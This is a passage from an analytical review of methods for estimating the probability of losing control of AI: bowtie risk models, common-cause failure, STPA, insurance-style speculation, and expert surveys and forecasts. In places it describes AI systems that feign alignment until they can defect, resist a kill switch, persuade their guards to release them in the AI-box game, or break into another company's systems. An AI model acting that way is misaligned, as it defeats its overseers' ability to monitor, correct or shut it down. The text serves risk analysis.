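"Scalable alignment" here means techniques that should keep working as systems become more capable. For example, the third threat, a system that behaves well until it can safely stop doing so, arises with a probability of 20%. Training to accept correction fails 60% of the time, which leaves 12%. Monitoring fails half the time, which leaves 6%, and scalable alignment fails 45% of the time, which leaves 2.7%. Adding up the six paths gives 12.4%.

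The modellers then replace each of the 23 inputs with a triangular distribution, which is set by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, with values near the most likely one coming up most often. For the third threat, the three values are 15%, 20% and 30%. Over 1,000 runs, the median probability of losing control is 12.8%, and 90% of the runs fall between 11.3% and 14.4%. The median is slightly above 12.4% because several of the threat ranges extend further above their most likely value than below it.

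Each run calculates a probability of losing control rather than simulating an AI system, and almost all of these probabilities are close to one in eight. The modellers write that the barriers avoid loss of control in about 87% of simulations, but no run has an outcome in which control is kept or lost.

### Where the inputs come from

The preprint's appendix explains the reasoning behind every input, which helps critics. According to its notes, no source directly states the range used for 11 of the 17 preventive barriers. For example, the 50% to 70% failure range for isolating an AI system draws on role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded some of the people playing his guard to let him out.

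Other inputs were originally estimates of something else. To support the 45% failure rate for alignment techniques, the notes cite Carlsmith's 40% for the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. That figure is his confidence in a claim about difficulty, not an estimate of how often a technique fails. The notes also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's one in ten for catastrophe from unaligned AI, both for this barrier and for the chance that the first threat arises. But Ord's figure is for the final disaster, after whatever safeguards people manage to put in place, so using it as a starting point and then applying barriers counts the safeguards twice.

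The modellers report that their result agrees with expert estimates. Since they derived the inputs from some of the same estimates, the agreement is weak confirmation at best.

The model also treats the six threats as mutually exclusive, although a system that hides its aims to gain power and then disables its off switch belongs in three of the rows. The probabilities that the threats arise add up to 89%, or 128% at the top of their ranges, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. Random draws from the published ranges would total more than 100% in nearly a tenth of runs. Treating the paths as independent instead lowers the central estimate only from 12.4% to 11.8%. The overlap is harder to correct because counting one disaster three times makes the estimate too high, while the model doesn't account for the possibility that the barriers on all three paths might each have a chance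 to stop it.

### Why the interval is so narrow

The interval is only about three percentage points wide, while experts on this subject differ by a factor of a hundred. It is narrow mostly because the inputs are drawn independently, though the modellers take it as a sign that the result is robust under their assumptions. When 23 inputs are drawn independently, high and low values tend to cancel out. In the same way, one roll of a die can give anything from 1 to 6, but the average of 23 rolls usually lands between 3 and 4.

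The probability is 4.3% with every input at the bottom of its published range and 30.1% with every input at the top. Drawing the inputs independently almost never gives a result near either extreme, but the inputs could easily all be wrong in the same direction. For example, if advanced systems turn out to be better at deception than people expect, monitoring, adversarial testing and alignment training will probably all fail more often than the table indicates. If all 23 inputs rose and fell together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6.4% to 23.5%.

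The preprint's own sensitivity test shows the same thing. Moving only the six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges gives 8.2%, and moving them to the top gives 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval.

The test also ranks the barriers. Changing the failure rate of alignment techniques changes the result by about 10% of its value in either direction, compared with 5% to 6% for governance or shutdown mechanisms and 4% for access control. This ranking is a weak basis for setting research priorities, because the modellers gave every barrier the same range, ten points either side of its central value. The ranking therefore largely reflects where they placed each barrier in the diagram, with alignment techniques on three paths and access control on one.

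Even the wider interval would not include uncertainty about the model itself. For example, the six threats do not include the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems, and more sampling would not account for a path missing from the model.

### When barriers fail together

Common-cause failure would remain a problem even if every failure rate in the table were exactly right. As with Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, the barriers' combined protection depends on how much their failures overlap. Three barriers that each fail half the time let through 12.5% of threats if they fail independently and 50% if they always fail together.

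Partial overlap falls in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance of some condition, such as evaluation awareness, that defeats all three barriers, and that each barrier otherwise fails independently 37.5% of the time. Each barrier still fails 50% of the time overall, but all three fail together in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³, or about 24%, of cases.

In the bowtie, the three barriers against a system that pretends to be aligned let through 13.5% of cases if they are independent, and up to 45% if their failures overlap as much as possible. Maximum overlap raises the path's contribution from 2.7% to 9%. Assuming it on every path raises the total from 12.4% to 37.7% with the same inputs. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but Dung and Mai's finding that alignment techniques share many weaknesses suggests that the failures are not independent. The modellers state that they assumed independence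 and warn that this may underestimate correlated failures. The effect is large enough that this warning should have appeared next to the headline number.

Touzet and colleagues recommend two tools for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. The hidden condition in the example would be one event, with an arrow to each of the three barriers. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions and specifies how strongly the variables are related, but it doesn't model the cause. Either tool would improve the bowtie, but analysts would still have to estimate the strength of the connections, and there is even less evidence about those than about the barriers.

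### The severity score

The right side of the bowtie shows six consequences, with severity ratings from 7 to 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. One of the worst is human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction. In the model, three barriers could prevent this outcome: emergency shutdown, which fails 70% of the time, emergency isolation (65%) and international enforcement (50%). Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 23% that all three fail. Given the model's 12.8% probability that people lose control by 2070, the probability that they lose control and then suffer this outcome is 0.128 × 0.23, or about 2.9%.

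The modellers combine the six consequences into an "expected severity" of 1.85. The abstract describes this score as conditional on losing control and concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios. But their stated formula includes the probability of losing control. For each consequence, it multiplies that probability by the probability that the mitigative barriers fail and by the severity, then adds the six results. With the central inputs, this gives about 1.8, close to the published figure.

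Removing the probability of losing control from the formula gives a score that is actually conditional on that loss, about 14. This exceeds the top of the scale because the formula adds the severities of consequences that can happen together. On the model's own inputs, a loss of control leads on average to 1.6 of the six consequences, with an average severity of 8.7. These inputs support the modellers' claim that mitigative barriers prevent roughly three-quarters of the harm, since the total without them would be 52, but not their claim that the remaining harm is low to moderate. The published score is low mainly because, in the model, control is probably never lost.

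The interval around the score, 1.75 to 1.96, is also odd. It extends about 6% either side of its midpoint, while the probability of losing control varies by about 12%. If each run had multiplied by its own probability, the score should have varied at least as much, so the calculation may have used one fixed probability throughout.

### Adapting the method to AI

Correcting these errors would improve the bowtie, but some researchers doubt that engineers' component models suit AI at all. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, measure how often each fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody's diagram included, so the researchers compare modelling one to modelling a control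 system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

They keep the engineers' method of tracing causes to consequences but change three parts of it. Assessors start from a list of a system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and look for hazards near each one. They then trace pathways from these aspects to harm in society, working forwards and backwards. Finally, they record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise figures. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

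Broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than an interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. A band from 10% to 100% contains both the bowtie's 12.4% and the 37.7% it gives with overlapping failures, and that is about as much precision as the evidence can support. But a government may well need to know whether the risk is nearer 10% or 40%. Bands also get wider when analysts multiply them. If three factors each have a band that spans a factor of ten, their product could fall anywhere in a range that spans a factor of a thousand.

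Touzet and colleagues put less weight on finding the right form of estimate, because none of the five industries they studied relies on probabilities alone. Nuclear regulators also require a plant to survive specified accidents, such as a major coolant pipe breaking, however unlikely these are. The American navy's submarine safety programme excludes probabilistic assessments from certification because nobody can verify them, and accepts only observations, measurements and tests. For new hazards with no record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, submarine engineers use probabilities to inform a design but not to certify it.

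By that standard, a loss-of-control estimate could help a developer decide where to add a safeguard but could never show that a system is safe. The submarine programme can be this strict because engineers can test a hull at a known pressure. Touzet and colleagues say that AI developers can't offer comparable guarantees because training produces systems whose internal workings nobody designed. They want more research into systems that people can verify. They also mention that Barrett and Baum drew fault trees in 2017 for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence but didn't put numbers on them.

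A static diagram such as the bowtie also can't show how a small problem compounds. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* can, because it uses Monte Carlo simulation to model how a pool of cooperative AI systems and a pool of uncooperative ones change over time. The uncertain inputs are rates, such as how often cooperative development accidentally produces uncooperative systems and how quickly people correct misbehaviour they detect. The simulation tests whether uncooperative AI labour stays below a 10% threshold. EleutherAI describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary, so the results don't translate directly into a probability of losing control.

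### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

None of these models can estimate the risk of a threat that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make this the central problem of *Dark Speculation*. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and they want institutions that keep moving events from the third group into the second.

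The model, a compound Poisson process, comes from insurance. Events occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. If a certain kind of AI disaster happens on average once in 50 years and costs $500 billion each time, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the chance of at least one such disaster in ten years is about 18%.

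One team writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost, so the people who made the scenario vivid don't also decide how likely it is. The idea follows an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never taken place, a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium in Atlanta. The scenario was specified down to the street corner and the wind speed.

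Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who relies on history will underestimate the risk compared with one who uses their process. If she notices only a quarter of the imagined risks, she misses three-quarters of their expected cost. This result follows from how the comparison is set up, and it doesn't show that the imagined risks are realistic. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses have no check against reality, and they treat the underwriters' errors as random noise that averages to zero. But underwriters who have read the same essays and seen the same films could all be wrong in the same direction, and repeating the exercise wouldn't correct that.

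The model suits sudden disasters better than slow ones. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave slowly changing risks out of the speculation process, which excludes most of what earlier sections called gradual loss of control. In its basic form, the model also assumes a constant rate of events. They suggest this assumption could suit a scheming AI system, which would avoid making its next move predictable. However, a constant rate is a poor fit for systems that become more capable every year, and for strict loss of control, which can happen only once.

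### Looking for unsafe interactions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) avoids these difficulties by not estimating probabilities. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* sets out four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who gives instructions to what and what feedback comes back. Next they identify control actions that would be unsafe, and finally work out why someone might take them.

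An action can be unsafe in four ways. A controller can fail to take it when necessary, take it when unnecessary, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. The bowtie gives the kill switch a failure rate of 60%, but even a switch that works perfectly doesn't help if the operator doesn't press it because the system's own reports look reassuring. She may also press it an hour too late because the system acts much faster than she does, or restart the system before anyone has found the fault. The paper's example is a system whose goals differ from those its designer intended, and which obeys the switch only when obeying doesn't interfere with its own goals.

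Developers can use these findings to identify fixes, such as giving the operator a source of information that the AI system can't alter. The findings also expose assumptions inside a number like 60%, which combines mechanical failure, human error and deliberate resistance. But STPA can't show which of two hazards is more likely, or how much removing one would reduce the overall risk. The paper doesn't claim that the method finds every hazard, and it leaves open whether the method could work for a superintelligence. If no effective control structure is possible for such a system, the analysis could at least show designers that they shouldn't build it.

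### How far the nuclear comparison goes

SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has tried the quantitative approach on AI-assisted cyberattacks, a more tractable subject. Its researchers built nine models, each divided into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at every stage and the damage done. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000. The researchers had to assume that the factors were independent, and they haven't yet checked the results against real incidents.

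They originally planned to extend the method to loss of control. When a critic objected that both cyberattacks and loss of control are very different from the nuclear case, they agreed about loss of control and said they were now taking a more qualitative approach to it. They were less willing to concede the point about cyberattacks, where it is at least possible to list plausible routes to harm.

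The critic thought that asking experts directly about the final outcome would usually give better estimates than multiplying their answers to narrow questions. The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a detailed model shows where people disagree. Both are real advantages, but the critic reasonably answered that if experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the pieces fit together. The model doesn't show this disagreement because it uses the structure its builder chose. The researchers would like to ask experts both kinds of question and compare the results, but they haven't yet had the time, or the money to pay enough experts.

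## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Asking people for the final probability takes much less work than building a model, and it produces most of the figures that newspapers quote. The largest source is AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The newest answers, from the 1,580 researchers in the title, date from December 2024, before any of the models released in 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026.

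In one survey question, respondents divide 100% among several long-run outcomes of advanced AI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as in 2016. It also reports that another research team got 2% from a similar question.

### What changing the wording does

AI Impacts also asks about extinction more directly, using different versions of the question for different respondents. The basic version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second adds a 100-year deadline. The third asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the 2024 figures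 come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Year | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |

The control version should have a lower answer than the basic version because it covers only extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. The basic version covers extinction caused by AI advances in any way, including a war fought with AI-designed weapons. Yet in 2023 the median for the control version was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one of the three versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the group's answers were inconsistent. The same thing happened in 2022, so it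 probably wasn't chance.

The most likely explanation is that naming a cause helps people imagine the disaster. Psychologists have often found that people rate a specific story as more probable than the broader event that contains it. If so, the extra five points reflect the wording of the question more than the risk from AI.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives less weight to the differences between versions of the question. It counts four versions, including the one about long-run outcomes, and notes that three had a median of 5% and one had 10%. It concludes that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on something like extinction, however the question is worded. This reasonably supports the claim that researchers don't dismiss the risk, but it doesn't settle whether the figure is 5% or 10%.

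None of these versions asks how likely people are to lose control. Even the control version asks about human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by losing control. A researcher who expects several harmful losses of control, all eventually reversed, could therefore honestly answer 1%. Portfolio doesn't report the control version separately for 2024, so the latest median for that version is 10%, from 2023.

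Wording matters at least as much when researchers forecast dates. In the 2024 edition, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the answer was 2098. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. Its example, from earlier data, is that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

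### Why the median doubled

Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the basic version of the question rose from 5% to 10%. That increase alone is not enough to show that researchers had become twice as worried.

If five researchers put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5%, but the 70% estimate raises the mean to 17.6%. If the middle researcher changed her answer from 5% to 10%, the median would double, while the mean would rise only to 18.6%.

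Something similar seems to have happened in the real survey, where the mean rose by about two points. People who are unsure of a probability usually choose round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, so the median tends to stay on one of these and then jump to the next. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents to the three versions in 2024 gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had written 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but not nearly twice as worried.

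The mean has its own weakness, since it depends heavily on a minority of respondents. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%, and they contribute most of the 18.2% average across the three versions. Even if each of them had given exactly 25%, they would account for 6.5 points of that average, and many gave more. The spread is therefore the most informative summary. About half of these researchers put the risk below 10%, a quarter between 10% and 25%, and a quarter put it higher.

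Public debate tends to leave out most of this detail. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 edition all amounted to the claim that researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the median view is a roughly 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, and it didn't include the condition that people keep building AI.

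### Who answers

For the 2024 edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six major venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 edition had a response rate of 15%. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, a reader objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

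Non-response bias doesn't go away when the sample gets larger. With a response rate of 10%, about 51% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more. Based on the replies alone, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the non-respondents would have put the risk lower, to about 95%, if they all would have put it at 10% or more. If, more plausibly, 30% of non-respondents would have given at least 10%, the share would be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30%, or about 32%, and the median would drop below 10%.

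The survey team compared response rates across groups of researchers in 2023 and found that most were similar. That makes it less likely that one kind of researcher dominates the results. But the team could compare only characteristics it knew about everyone it invited, and it didn't know what those who didn't respond thought about extinction. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented among those invited, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

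*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event about the risk at Harvard University, which used a version of AI Impacts' basic question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The researchers attribute the difference from AI Impacts' results partly to self-selection, because the audience had chosen to attend. But they had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked it more than two years later. It is not known how much each of these changes contributed.

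People also answer differently when nobody mentions extinction first. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an international survey in which over 4,000 researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. The order of concerns was similar in AI Impacts' 2024 edition, where 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. As Portfolio says, these findings are consistent with the 10% median. A person can think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening. But the findings suggest that many respondents hadn't settled on a probability until AI Impacts asked for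 one.

Some experts had apparently never encountered the arguments for AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025, ranging from graduate students to published authors. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for Carlsmith's point that power helps with almost any objective. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, some respondents had thought about the risk much more than others when they gave their estimates.

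*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports on asking 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The researchers warn that the answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts.

### When catastrophe means something smaller

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 2026, reported a much more alarming result. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and thought that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual.

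The experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous estimates, see how the others reasoned, and revise their answers over successive rounds. This encourages people to correct mistakes without deferring to the most senior participant, but their estimates can also converge without becoming more accurate.

The number is high mainly because the study defined catastrophe broadly. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy would also qualify. Five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that people would adopt cost-effective safeguards. The study can help a government choose among AI risks.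 Its 10% is unrelated to the 10% in AI Impacts' survey, although the two figures are easy to quote together.

### The persuasion tournament

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practice making numerical forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine subject expertise with forecasting skill in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom specialized in particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then argued in mixed teams and revised their answers. The institute rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

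The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. IDM gives the tournament's result as near 3%, but that is only the experts' figure. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. Months of discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates closer together, although participants had a reason to persuade each other.

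Which group deserves more trust depends on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. The superforecasters have some advantages. They are used to starting from base rates, they notice when a vivid scenario requires too many steps, and they have no career stake in the danger being real. The AI experts may have entered the field because they already thought the risk was high.

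But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so, such as elections and commodity prices. These questions resemble earlier ones, and the forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Very small probabilities take much longer to check. If 100 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, there is only about a 5% chance that none will happen, compared with about 68% if each has a 0.38% chance. It would therefore take about a hundred comparable, resolved forecasts to tell with much confidence which group's estimates were more accurate, and there are none for extinction.

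### What eight weeks of argument changed

In 2023 the institute tried a more intensive approach with eleven experts who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% among the concerned experts and 0.1% among the sceptics. For eight weeks they read, discussed each other's arguments and looked for the sources of their disagreement. At the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

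Both groups thought it about 90% likely that very capable AI would exist by 2100. Like Carlsmith's reviewers, they disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics expected slower change and more opportunities for people to respond.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. Both sides could apparently fit most of what might happen by 2030 into their existing views.

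The groups were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics then gave 30% and the concerned participants 40%. These answers suggest that the sceptics did expect serious trouble from AI, but more slowly or in another form. That would put their view closer to gradual loss of control than the figure of 0.12% implies.

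### Underestimating progress

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to check than forecasts of AI risk, and many have underestimated progress. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This result alone doesn't discredit the forecasters, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But participants also underestimated progress on several other tests, and the superforecasters were generally further off than the experts.

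The forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys have also moved earlier each time. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better than people by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. People with accurate beliefs should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. Three moves in the same direction, two of them large, suggest that earlier respondents underestimated the pace of progress. This evidence isn't conclusive, because different researchers answered each time and the event hasn't happened yet.

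The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and scores its forecasts as they come due. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round that opened on 20 April 2026. It includes forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80% success, the best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months. METR added an early version of Anthropic's much stronger Mythos model on 8 May, while the round was still open, so anyone who answered in the first two weeks did so without that result.

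In the same round, the superforecasters' median date for a model that completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median and nine years earlier than the public's. On this question, the pattern from 2022, when superforecasters were the group that expected slower progress, has reversed.

Underestimating AI progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the risk. The sceptics in the paired project were already about 90% sure of very capable AI by 2100, so raising that to 100% would increase their 0.12% risk estimate only to about 0.13%. Faster progress matters much more if it leaves people less time to prepare, because then it also raises the chance of catastrophe once the systems exist. Forecasts of that chance have no track record. The institute also compared tournament participants' near-term accuracy with their views on extinction and found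 no clear relationship, so the most accurate forecasters so far don't favour either side.

In late spring 2026 the institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. People could check this forecast afterwards, unlike a forecast of extinction. Bloomberg itself concluded that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

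An experienced institute initially reported one of its expert panel's answers as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panel members would later say that the rapid scenario matched reality best. The institute corrected the report after a critic complained, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. This is different from a 23% probability of rapid progress, because someone could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23% of her colleagues to say that it was.

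### Polls and personal numbers in autumn 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is probably a poll by the publication Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes that poll, which was conducted online between 1 and 9 October with 103 respondents. Nearly 40% wanted development slowed, so the two reports would agree if somewhat more than 10% wanted it stopped.

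The Cybernews respondents had written or contributed to papers on AI, including unreviewed preprints. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way. About 30% thought it very plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. These answers don't give probabilities, since one respondent may use "plausible" for a 2% chance and another for a 40% chance.

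When AI Impacts asked a much larger sample in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Opinion may have shifted after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in summer 2026. But the polls used different questions and samples, so they can't show how much opinion has changed.

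The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said too little is known to make any estimate. Survey results usually leave out that answer, because a median can only include people who gave a number.

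Individual researchers also spoke publicly about the risk that autumn. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing his colleagues' views and gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but its opening summary gives Hubinger's figure as a 10% chance "this decade", which ends about six years sooner than the period he gave.

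Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half in an interview with the non-profit Palisade Research, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The article gives no time horizon for his figure. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, interviewed for the same series, gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

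Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at about one in three. NDTV Profit reports that he called this an intuitive assessment based on his experience rather than the result of a formal model. By contrast, the physicist Max Tegmark's 90% estimate comes from experiments on weaker systems overseeing stronger ones.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives a range of 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The same article lists 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk, and points out that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Axios'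 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds that people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas people outside hear it as they would hear a failure rate for an aeroplane. Some critics think such numbers shouldn't guide policy at all. Anyone who does use one should at least ask the person who gave it whether they meant it as a failure rate or as an expression of uncertainty.

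## Whether a single probability is the right measure

The best-known case against letting such numbers guide policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor. They don't mind academics forecasting extinction, and they think companies may find the forecasts useful, but they object to governments basing policy on them.

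Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops developers from releasing AI models openly because experts put the risk of extinction at 10%, the companies that lose money are entitled to ask where the 10% came from. They think people should ask for the evidence behind a probability of extinction from AI, just as everyone would if two academics announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years.

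### Three ways to justify a number

They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Insurers predict a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing one is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether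 developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe today's technology and not the systems people worry about.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to sizes nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has comparable equations for technological progress or for how governments behave. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the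 brain, but those estimates don't address whether people would keep control of it.

Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI system accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

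### Whether a track record would help

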